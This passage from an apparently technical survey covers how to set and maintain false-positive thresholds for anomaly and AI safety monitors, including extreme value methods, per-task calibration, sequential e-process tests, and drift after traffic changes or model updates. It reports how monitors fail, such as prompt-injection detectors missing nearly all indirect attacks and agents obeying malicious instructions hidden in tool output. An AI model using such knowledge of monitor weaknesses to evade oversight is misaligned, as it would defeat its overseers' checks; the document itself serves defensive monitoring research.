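Much of the current use of extreme value theory in anomaly detection follows Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*. Their algorithm, SPOT, starts with about 1,000 observations, puts the cutoff at the 98th percentile, and calculates a threshold with the formula above. It then handles each new score in one of three ways:

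- A score above the threshold raises an alarm, and SPOT leaves it out of all later calculations.
- A score between the cutoff and the threshold joins the excesses, and SPOT refits the curve and updates the threshold.
- A score below the cutoff only adds one to n.

SPOT needs no labels, stores only the excesses, and handled more than 1,000 values a second on a 2017 laptop. It assumes the scores are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. A second version subtracts a moving average first to follow drift. SPOT excludes scores that trigger alarms from its updates, which keeps attacks from raising the threshold but also excludes false alarms. If the first alarm threshold is too low, SPOT therefore discards the scores that would show this.

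The original tests of SPOT provide little evidence about extrapolation. In one, Siffer and colleagues ran SPOT 100 times on 15,000 normally distributed values with a target of 0.1%. The average error in the threshold was low and shrank as data accumulated. But about 15 values in each run should lie above a 0.1% threshold, so by the end SPOT was estimating a quantile within the range of its data. A small error in the threshold can also produce a large error in the FPR. For normal scores, a threshold 5% too low at this target raises the FPR by about two-thirds.

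The other main test was to detect network attacks in a 15-minute recording of internet traffic. SPOT scored 50-millisecond windows by their share of connection-request packets, with a target of 0.01%. Flagging every traffic flow in windows that raised an alarm caught 86% of malicious flows, with under 4% false positives. The target applied to windows and these results count flows, so the false positive rate doesn't show that SPOT missed its target. A window can contain both malicious and benign flows, so even a correct alarm can flag benign ones.

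Later users have often applied SPOT where they did not need to extrapolate. In *Is It Worth It?*, Rewicki, Denzler and Niebling (2023) used it to set thresholds for five of the six anomaly detectors they compared, with a target of 1% and the first tenth of each detector's scores as the starting data. The shortest of their 250 series had 6,674 points, so they could usually have used an ordinary quantile. Tonini and colleagues let users of their industrial monitor set the threshold at either the largest training score or a peaks-over-threshold estimate with a target of 0.1%. The first option requires no fitting, but the size of the training set determines its FPR, so the operator cannot choose it.

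### Head-to-head tests

The most direct comparison of threshold rules is in *LSTM-Based Anomaly Detection* (Davis, Raina and Jagannathan, 2019), which used 11 series from seven data sets covering road traffic, taxi demand, heartbeats and the temperature of a machine. Davis and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the next values in a series and treated large prediction errors as suspicious. They set the error threshold in three ways, using a rule based on normally distributed errors, peaks over threshold, and Tukey's rule, which puts the threshold three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. The table shows their results averaged over the 11 series. Recall is another name for the detection rate, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

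| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Peaks over threshold | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Tukey's quartile rule | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

Peaks over threshold had a higher F1 than the normal rule on seven series and tied with it on four. Tukey's rule won only on the heartbeats. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't test false-positive control. Davis and colleagues tuned the normal rule to maximise F1 on data that contained known anomalies, and chose the target q for peaks over threshold so that it caught every anomaly in its starting data. They didn't tune Tukey's rule. Many of the series also had only a few anomalies.

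They also report that the tails fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, but they rejected a fit only when its p-value was below 0.001. At the usual 0.05 level, they would have rejected the fit for four of the seven data sets. The evidence against a normal distribution was far stronger, so the test supports dropping the normal assumption more clearly than it supports adopting the generalized Pareto.

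Pasche and colleagues compared their hybrid with ordinary conformal calibration on the daily flow of the river Aare at Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. Both methods gave more weight to calibration days from the same season. For budgets below 5%, the conformal limits were exceeded too often, except at the two strictest budgets, where they were infinite. The hybrid gave finite limits and stayed within budget for every prediction model. The test was weak at the strictest budget, 0.01%, because only 1.4 exceedances were expected in the whole test period. A method with twice the intended exceedance rate would still have had about a 23% chance of passing.

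The FPR can be far from its target. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, put the cutoff at the 98th percentile, set a target FPR of 1%, and used the empirical quantile when there were fewer than 30 excesses. Their reported true negative rates imply an FPR of 2.3% on one mission and 19.9% on the other. They state that the target is not a guaranteed FPR.

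Extrapolation is unlikely to be the cause, because a 1% threshold is barely above a cutoff that 2% of scores exceed, and γ hardly affects the threshold there. Month-to-month changes in the telemetry are a more likely cause. The system also moves its threshold only a twentieth of the way towards each month's new estimate. It merges alarms less than six hours apart, which may count the normal readings between them as false positives.

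There seems to be no published head-to-head test on an AI safety detector's scores. Zhou's toxicity scores give the best idea of the precision to expect, though not all of them come from benign text. For Qwen2.5-3B, the top 1% of 30,000 logits gave a γ of −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.134 to 0.110. Across that interval, with the fitted scale held fixed, the threshold for a 0.001% target ranges from 4.5 to 10.3 times the scale above the cutoff.

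## What happens to the false-positive rate when a detector scores every token or step?

The false-positive rate (FPR) per task usually rises, because every extra score is another chance of a false alarm. If a detector has an FPR of 5% per step and scores ten steps of each harmless task, it could raise a false alarm on 5% to 50% of those tasks, or about 40% if the steps are independent. To control false alarms per task, an operator has to calibrate on whole tasks, and the simplest way is to use the highest score in each one.

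### Why the per-step rate isn't enough

Suppose a detector looks at a benign unit, such as a conversation, m times, and each look has a probability p of a false alarm. The unit's FPR is at least p, because an alarm at any one look is an alarm for the whole unit. It is at most mp, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. Therefore

p ≤ FPR per unit ≤ min(1, mp).

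Both extremes are possible. If the same 5% of tasks trigger the detector at all ten steps, the FPR per task is 5%. If no task triggers it more than once, the FPR per task is 50%. If the looks are independent, the detector raises no alarm at any of them with probability (1 − p)^m, so the FPR per unit is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The table gives this rate for three values of p.

| Looks per unit | p = 5% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
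|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

With a per-token false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of 1,000-token replies if the scores were independent. The real figure is usually lower because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so false alarms cluster.

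The operator can't find out where in this range a detector lies by collecting more per-step data. As Gao points out, two detectors can have the same per-step score distributions, and so the same per-step FPR and AUROC, but different per-task FPRs. With a million more labelled steps, the operator could estimate the 5% per-step FPR more precisely but still not know whether the per-task FPR is 5% or 50%. The per-task FPR depends on how false alarms group within tasks, so the operator needs data that keep each task's steps together. Similarly, if an agent may retry a task several times, a threshold calibrated on single attempts doesn't control false alarms per task.

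In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight language models look for errors in 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. In one condition, a model judged each step in turn, and a single flagged step was enough to flag the whole solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%. This condition also hid the later steps from the models, so repeated looks were not the only difficulty.

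*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a classifier that checks an answer one sentence at a time. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of benign ones. That threshold was chosen to stop harmful answers early, and the paper suggests a stricter one where false alarms matter more.

### Calibrating on each unit's highest score

An operator can control the FPR per unit by dividing the budget by the number of looks, m. This works because the FPR per unit can't exceed m times the FPR per look. But the operator has to know m in advance, and the threshold is higher than necessary if false alarms cluster. With 1,000 looks and a 1% budget, each look gets 0.001%, and a conformal threshold at that level needs 99,999 calibration items.

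A better way is to calibrate on the highest score in each benign unit. A detector with a constant threshold fires somewhere in a unit exactly when the unit's highest score exceeds the threshold, so the operator can treat that score as the unit's only one. The conformal and high-probability rules then apply as before, except that n is the number of units. For a 1% budget, 99 benign conversations are enough for a finite threshold.

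Scores within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, but the conversations must be exchangeable, and a high-probability guarantee requires them to be independent. Checking a conversation while it is in progress needs no further correction, because the highest score so far can't exceed the final maximum.

Applying the false-positive budget to whole conversations instead of single replies raises the threshold, by an amount that depends on the tail of the score distribution. Suppose each conversation has 50 independent replies. For standard normal scores, the threshold for a 1% budget rises from 2.33 per reply to 3.54 per conversation. For the power law P(S > s) = s^(−2), it rises from 10 to about 71. A harmful conversation also gives the detector several chances to fire, but with a heavy tail, at least one reply has to score extremely high to trigger an alarm.

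The guarantee holds on average over the mix of conversation lengths in the calibration set. In this example, a 10-reply conversation has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm and a 500-reply conversation has a 9.6% chance. If users start having longer conversations, the overall FPR rises even if the score distribution for individual replies stays the same.

### Thresholds that change over time

A constant threshold works poorly if benign scores drift upwards during a task. One version of *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots, adds up its readings from the start of a run, so the score can only rise. A constant threshold would have to be above the totals that successful runs reach by the end, so it would be slow to catch early failures.

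SAFE instead uses a time-varying conformal band, in which the threshold at step t is the average score at that step plus a margin. The calculation has three parts:

1. Estimate the average and the spread of successful runs' scores at each step.
2. For each calibration run, find the largest number of spreads by which its score exceeds the average at any step.
3. Take the conformal threshold for these largest values, and multiply it by the spread at each step to get the margin.

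This method still calibrates on each run's maximum, but it first rescales the score at each step. If successful runs are exchangeable, the probability that a new one ever crosses the band is at most alpha. The average and spread should come from different runs than the margin. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a band, because a fixed threshold doesn't account for how failure scores naturally change during a run.

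A constant threshold can catch more failures than a band at a similar FPR, as Podolinsky and colleagues found when they compared the two on their robot probe, averaging over 14 runs. On familiar tasks with a 10% budget, the constant threshold caught 53% of failures in time with an FPR of 9.3%, while the band caught 34% with an FPR of 9.8%. At a 30% budget, the constant threshold caught 83% and the band 71%, and by 50% they were almost equal. The probe's score doesn't accumulate, so the band probably had less drift to correct. Each calibration set also had only 66 to 90 successful episodes, which makes the average and spread at each step noisy.

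### Sequential tests

A maximum uses only the most suspicious step. A sequential test can add up evidence from many steps, each too weak to justify an alarm, and modern versions do this with an e-process. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the standard definition. An e-process is a quantity E_t that starts at 1 and is never negative. If the null hypothesis is true, which here means that the unit is benign, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, including one chosen by looking at the data so far. Ville's inequality then gives

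P(E_t ever reaches 1/alpha) ≤ alpha.

To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, the detector sounds the alarm when the e-process E_t reaches 20. This bound holds however often the operator looks, whereas an ordinary p-value is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An e-process is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays games that are fair or worse, and so has at most a 5% chance of ever having $20.

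*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) describes a common construction that multiplies one factor per step. Each factor must have an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything seen so far. A likelihood ratio meets this condition. Suppose that 10% of steps in benign tasks and 40% of steps in harmful tasks get a high score, independently of each other. A high score multiplies E_t by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and any other score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The expected factor on a benign task is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. If the first three steps all get high scores, E_t reaches 16 after the second and 64 after the third, which triggers the alarm. A threshold on the highest score would give the same result for one high score as for three.

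*Who Drifted* (2026) monitored a language model that grades other models' outputs, to see whether its grading had changed. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation without such a correction, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. An e-process raised them on 3%.

A likelihood ratio requires exact probabilities, which nobody knows for a real safety detector. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ratio by training a classifier for each step on labelled successful and failed agent runs. Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false alarm rate when the ratio is estimated. In the paper's main tests, a variant of the 1/alpha threshold exceeded its false alarm target on two of three datasets.

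Their preferred method sets the threshold using the highest estimated ratio in each successful calibration run. Its guarantee comes from this calibration on per-run maxima, so it would hold for any score. The e-process theory is useful only for choosing a score that should reveal failures quickly.

### One threshold against a sequential test

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested whether a sequential test improves on a constant threshold. They calibrated the constant threshold in two ways. The first, conformal risk control, guarantees the false-positive rate on average, and here it amounts to a conformal threshold on each safe sequence's highest score. The second gives a high-probability guarantee by using the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, a general-purpose upper confidence limit, on the false-positive rate. An exact binomial limit would be slightly less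 strict, and it applies because each safe sequence either raises a false alarm or doesn't.

They compared these thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, one using the 1/alpha threshold and the other the calibrated threshold. All four monitors used the same scores.

| Data | Target | Source of scores | Each look covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Wrong answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 or Mistral-7B | A model trained to grade mathematical reasoning | A reasoning step |
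| FineHarm | Harmful replies | A classifier trained on this dataset | A token |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Successful attacks in conversations | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | A turn |

Both constant thresholds and the calibrated e-valuator kept false-alarm rates within targets ranging from 5% to 50%. The 1/alpha version of e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's answers, presumably because of errors in the estimated ratio.

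Neither approach was consistently better at detection. On MATH, the high-probability threshold and the calibrated e-valuator were about equal, and the average-guarantee threshold caught more than the high-probability one. On FineHarm, the constant thresholds did best and caught nearly everything. On Red Teaming, the calibrated e-valuator did best but caught less than 80%.

The constant thresholds raised their correct alarms earlier on all three datasets, about halfway through the sequence on MATH. But Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over unsafe sequences that the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches a difficult case late looks slower than one that misses it.

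Sadhuka and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the sequential test. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, their calibrated sequential test caught 78% of failed runs with a 40% budget, compared with 36% for a calibrated threshold on the raw scores. Part of that gap arose because the raw-score threshold used less of its budget, with an FPR of 12% against 31% for the sequential test. Coarse scores may explain the unused budget, since for two of the three agents a language model produced the scores as written probabilities. On MATH with a 30% budget, the sequential test stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8.

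The two sets of results conflict, probably in part because the studies used different scores and measured delay differently. A sequential test should help most when evidence builds up over many mildly suspicious steps. But it needs labelled harmful examples to estimate the ratio, while a constant threshold needs only benign ones. That is a good reason to start with the constant threshold when attacks change quickly.

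The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the grading model's scores with Mistral's own token probabilities, detection at a 30% budget fell from over 90% to around 50%. They also acknowledge that a constant threshold ignores trends over time, and that any weakness in the scores, including vulnerability to deliberate attack, carries over to the monitor. They tested no budget below 5%, so their results provide little evidence about the much stricter budgets that a busy service needs.

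### Unit-level calibration in four settings

Gao calibrated monitors on unit maxima in four settings, with budgets of 5% and 10% and 95% confidence:

- **High-stakes inputs:** The monitor judges whether a user's input concerns a high-stakes situation. Each input is a unit.
- **Refusals:** The monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model writes anything. Each request is a unit.
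- **AgentDojo:** The monitor predicts whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Each unit is a set of ten attempts at the same case.
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** The monitor predicts whether a browser agent will fail at a task in customer-management software. All runs based on the same task template form one unit.

The table shows results for monitors that combine activations with visible text.

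| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | FPR and TPR, 5% budget | FPR and TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao wanted at least 80% detection at both budgets, and no setting reached that. Adding activations to visible text still helped in two settings. At the 5% budget, it raised detection from 37.7% to 64.2% for high-stakes inputs and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals.

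The shortfalls had three causes, each with a different remedy. ST-WebAgentBench had too few benign calibration units to set a threshold at either budget. More benign tasks would fix this, though they wouldn't guarantee good detection.

The refusal monitor had enough calibration data, but its scores didn't separate the two classes well enough. With activations alone, it caught 71.9% at the 5% budget. Removing the 95% confidence requirement raised this to only 74.8%, so more calibration data would help little, and the operator would need a better detector. The combined monitor had the same problem on AgentDojo. At the 5% budget, it caught one of 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

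AgentDojo's calibration data didn't match its test data. At the 10% budget, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 benign maxima, which should give an average FPR of about 5%. In the test, the activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so on 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, even allowing for random variation in the threshold. The two sets involved different user tasks, which may explain the mismatch.

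In the AgentDojo rates, a case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts triggered the monitor, and as a detection if any of its unsafe attempts did. Of the 82 test cases, 31 had both kinds of attempt and counted towards both rates. The rates therefore don't describe ordinary use, in which an agent might attempt a task only once. They would also be different for a monitor that stopped the agent at the first alarm, because this would prevent later attempts.

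Gao also recalibrated with fewer attempts per case. At the 5% budget, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt each, but only 2 of 38 with ten. These counts are too small for a precise comparison. With a single attempt, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used.

AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, so Gao classes the test as having insufficient support. The excess false alarms are still hard to attribute to the small test set, because the 95% interval for 14 out of 75 is 10.6% to 29.3%. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo covered one type of attack, and ST-WebAgentBench covered one application. For the other two settings, Gao had already seen earlier results on the same benchmarks. None of the tests included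 attackers who adapt to the monitor or measured the cost of reviewing alarms.

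## How far does a fixed threshold drift when benign traffic changes?

In published tests, changes in traffic or in the underlying model have moved the false-positive rate (FPR) at a fixed threshold to as little as about a twentieth of its target and as much as 94 times its target. Thresholds set for a low target FPR are the most fragile, because a little new high-scoring traffic is enough to exceed the target. AUROC can stay almost constant while the FPR multiplies, so it is a poor warning sign.

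### Which changes move the false-positive rate

At a fixed threshold t, the FPR is the chance that a random benign item scores above t. It can change only if the benign items change or the detector scores them differently.

| Change | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| New topics or languages among benign users | Can rise or fall | Unchanged |
| Longer inputs or conversations | Can rise or fall, depending on how the detector combines token scores | Can rise or fall if attacks get longer too |
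| A different mix of benign users | Moves towards the rate of the group that grew | Unchanged |
| An update to the monitored model | Can rise or fall if the detector is a probe | Can rise or fall if the detector is a probe |
| New attacks | Unchanged | Usually falls |

A model update matters most for probes, because they read the model's activations. A separate classifier that reads only user prompts gives the same prompt the same score before and after the update. If the classifier also reads the model's replies, its scores can change when the update changes how the model writes.

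New attacks don't change the FPR, but they can change the flag rate, which is usually all an operator can see. A rise in the flag rate could therefore mean more attacks or more false alarms.

A change in the mix of users can change the FPR even if every prompt keeps the same score. In an earlier example, 90% of benign requests had an FPR of 0.5% and the other 10% had an FPR of 5.5%, for an overall rate of 1%. If the smaller group grows to 20% of requests, the overall rate becomes 1.5%.

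### A bound for any change

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let P be the old distribution of benign scores, Q the new one, and ε the distance between them. Scoring above t is one such event, so

Q(S > t) ≤ P(S > t) + ε.

This bound holds for every threshold, including one computed from calibration data, as long as the new items are independent of that data. Averaging both sides over calibration sets gives the earlier alpha + ε bound for conformal thresholds. A high-probability guarantee at level alpha likewise becomes one at level alpha + ε, with the same delta.

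Under this bound, the FPR can exceed a tight budget by a larger factor than a loose one. With a 0.1% budget, a distance of 1% allows an FPR of up to 1.1%, which is 11 times the budget. With a 5% budget, the same distance allows up to 6%, or 1.2 times the budget.

The FPR reaches alpha + ε only if all the probability that moves goes from below the threshold to above it. If new users whose prompts always trigger the detector replace 1% of benign traffic, the FPR rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If their prompts never trigger it, the distance between the old and new distributions could be just as large, but the FPR would fall slightly.

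Most changes are far from the worst case. If normally distributed scores all rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, ε is about 4%, so the bound allows an FPR of up to 4.1%, but the actual FPR rises only from 0.1% to 0.14%. The bound is also hard to use because the operator would have to know ε to within a fraction of the FPR budget. Estimating ε that precisely takes at least as much new benign data as measuring the FPR directly.

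### Three threshold rules under the same changes

Once the operator has fixed a threshold, the rule that produced it has no further effect. Sigma, quantile and extreme value thresholds drift differently only because the rules set them at different values.

This example uses a budget of 0.1%, a large calibration set, and scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the scores are normal, all three rules put the threshold at about 3.09. If the scores follow the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the sigma rule still gives 3.09 because it assumes normality, while the other two give about 5.9. The table shows the FPR after three changes. In the last one, a new segment replaces 1% of benign traffic, and its scores are normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1.

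| Change | Normal scores, any rule | t-distribution, sigma rule | t-distribution, quantile or extreme value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.64% | 0.10% |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 0.48% | 1.03% | 0.13% |
| Scores spread out by 25% | 0.67% | 1.17% | 0.19% |
| New high-scoring segment | 1.07% | 1.60% | 0.28% |

When benign scores spread out, the FPR at a correctly placed threshold rises less if the tail is heavy. A 25% spread multiplies the FPR by 6.7 for normal scores but by only 1.9 for the t-distribution. Far out in a power-law tail, spreading the scores by a factor c multiplies the FPR by c^(1/γ), however small the FPR budget is. In a normal tail, the multiplier grows as the budget shrinks, reaching about 32 for the same 25% spread at a 0.001% budget. However, the heavy-tailed threshold is higher, so it detects fewer attacks. An attack that scores 5 triggers an alarm at the normal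 threshold of 3.09 but not at the t-distribution threshold of 5.9.

A new segment of benign traffic adds to the false alarm rate its share of traffic times the fraction of its items that score above the threshold. An extreme value threshold set for a 0.001% budget may be above most of the segment's scores, but the segment can still exceed the budget. If it makes up 1% of traffic and 1% of its items score above the threshold, it adds 0.01%, ten times the budget.

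If the operator recomputes the threshold on the new traffic, all three rules adjust exactly to a change of location or scale, but they differ when a new segment arrives. In the t-distribution example, the quantile threshold rises from 5.9 to 6.8 and brings the FPR back to 0.1%. The sigma threshold rises only to 3.5, which leaves the FPR at 1.4%. The extreme value threshold depends on the cutoff, because a single smooth curve is a bad fit for a tail with a bump.

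### New kinds of benign traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to real user prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat. On ToxicChat, the false positive rate of MTK, the detector they studied most closely, ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four language models. On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

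Some overshoot is expected with only 200 calibration prompts, but chance alone would rarely produce an FPR above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR on ToxicChat than calibrating on Dolly did, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, so mislabelled attacks are less likely to have caused the excess.

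Calibrating on curated prompts also makes a detector seem to catch more attacks than it would within the budget. On Llama-2, a linear probe caught 95.4% of attacks at a threshold set on Dolly but 70.5% at one set on ToxicChat.

The overrun can be even larger for email. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) calibrated phishing detectors for a 1% FPR on older public email and tested them on a 2025 collection, where they flagged 20.2% to 22.9% of legitimate messages. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. Across three calibration sources, the FPR was 9 to 94 times the budget. When Bista and colleagues moved their BERT classifier between two older email collections, its FPR only about doubled.

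A more cautious rank would not have solved the problem, because even a threshold above every legitimate validation email left an FPR of 8.9%. The validation emails came from a different distribution than the emails the threshold was applied to, and a high-probability guarantee only protects against an unlucky sample from the right distribution.

The detectors were still good at ranking phishing above legitimate mail, and thresholds set on the new mail worked. But an organisation that has just adopted a detector may have no labelled mail of its own. Hakim and colleagues therefore built a detector whose score depends only on fixed rules and similarity to known phishing. They expected this score to transfer better because one phishing campaign reaches many organisations, while legitimate mail differs between them. On the new mail, it detected 86.4% of phishing with an FPR of 5.4%, which is a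 large improvement but still more than five times the budget.

Temporary changes can cause drift too. Ha, Beuster and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic*, tested four intrusion detectors on an industrial network that used private 5G. The detectors scored five-second windows of encrypted traffic against fixed thresholds. On stable benign traffic, their FPRs were between 4.60% and 4.99%. When the researchers made devices restart, reconnect or briefly lose their connection, the FPRs rose to between 5.14% and 7.59%.

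Most of the increase came during and shortly after these events. The FPRs were between 6.94% and 13.42% in those periods, which covered 27.1% of the test, and between 4.47% and 5.96% at other times. The overall rate is a time-weighted average of the two, so it depends on how often devices reconnect. Each ten-minute recording contained two deliberate disruptions, so a quieter network would probably show less drift.

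Leong (2026) found in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a monitor for drift in classifier scores raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on varied production traffic unless it was recalibrated on representative traffic.

Sometimes no threshold would work, because the detector can't rank attacks above benign items in the new traffic. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on new data sources, comparing thresholds set for a 1% FPR on the original source with thresholds reset on each new source's benign items. On two sets of indirect injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in documents, one detector scored benign documents so high that the reset threshold had to be 1.0, the maximum. At that threshold, it missed 98.3% of attacks in one set and 99.3% in the other. AUROCs on the indirect attacks were between 0.42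 and 0.62, close to chance.

An operator can tell whether the problem is the threshold or the detector by resetting the threshold on new benign traffic and measuring detection again. If detection is still good, only the threshold was wrong, but if it collapses, the operator needs a better detector.

### Longer inputs and conversations

The effect of input length on a probe depends on how the probe combines token scores. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and synthetic conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold using only short prompts. For the long-context test, they took ordinary coding requests from their short test set and added whole code repositories, which raised the average length above 900,000 tokens. Because the requests were the same, the change in false positive rate mostly reflects the added material.

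The table shows results for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts from written instructions. The conversations are harmless discussions of cybersecurity that resemble attacks.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary short prompts | FPR, long prompts | FPR, security conversations | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 99.13% |
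| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 1.88% | 43.97% | 70.49% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over a short window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 6.06% |

Averaging over the whole input dilutes a short harmful request, so the first linear probe missed almost every long attack while its FPR fell. Taking the maximum instead raises scores on long inputs, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. The two linear probes had the same kind of training and differed mainly in how they combined scores, yet one had 27 times the other's FPR on long prompts.

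In Kramár and colleagues' table, the standard attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed most long attacks, which is the reverse of their statement that attention probes fire too often on long inputs. The version they chose for further tests, which takes the highest average over a short window, was a good compromise. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked. That probe had a false positive rate of 1.17% and missed 1.34% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much.

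These results don't show how well a fixed FPR budget holds, because Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise a weighted mix of errors. They also validated on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding but tested on ordinary prompts that were all about coding, so even the first column involves a change of topic. The conversation results are also imprecise. Their published rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests the test had only 61 conversations.

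The table has only one threshold per detector, so it also can't show whether the averaging probes had stopped ranking long attacks above benign traffic or just needed a lower threshold.

### Updates to the monitored model

A probe can lose accuracy when the model it monitors changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and likely refusals. Duan then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes on them.

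After quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. It fell that much in 43% of tests after fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, and in 54% after fine-tuning on top of a quantized model. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and refusal probes the least.

The losses were larger at low false-positive rates (FPRs). For probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in detection at a 1% FPR. Those detection rates measure ranking at a chosen FPR, so we can't infer from them what FPR the old threshold would have produced, and Duan did not measure it.

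Probes retrained on the updated models' activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information the probes relied on was still present. Duan also tried a repair without labels, which runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. This succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, although success only meant recovering at least half the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70.

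In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set thresholds for a 1% FPR, and then replaced the underlying model with a later public version. Across 18 tests on 16 updates, the FPR at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. None of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's AUROC criteria.

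The FPR rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911. Detection rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, so an operator who tested only on attacks would have thought the detector had improved. Moving from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model cut the FPR to about a twentieth of its previous value and lowered detection from 73.8% to 36.5%.

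Most of this drift came from changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. For nine of the updates, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then checked whether this reproduced the change in FPR. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and model layer, compared with 73.0% when they shifted the scores without stretching them. Among the 22 combinations where the FPR had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the shares were 77.3% with both adjustments and 40.9% with shifting alone.

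The FPR usually drifted more at a 1% target than at a 5% target. In the test with the largest rise, it grew by a factor of about 17 at the 1% target and 5 at the 5% target, averaged over repeated splits of the data. Even at the 5% target, it at least doubled or fell by at least half in six of the 18 tests.

False alarms can also increase for some users while the overall FPR stays acceptable. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the FPR rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous.

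Eight of the ten large increases were among the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one. The other nine tests mostly compared successive instruction-tuned versions, and the FPR doubled in two of them and halved in one. Updates between chat models may therefore cause less drift, but the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

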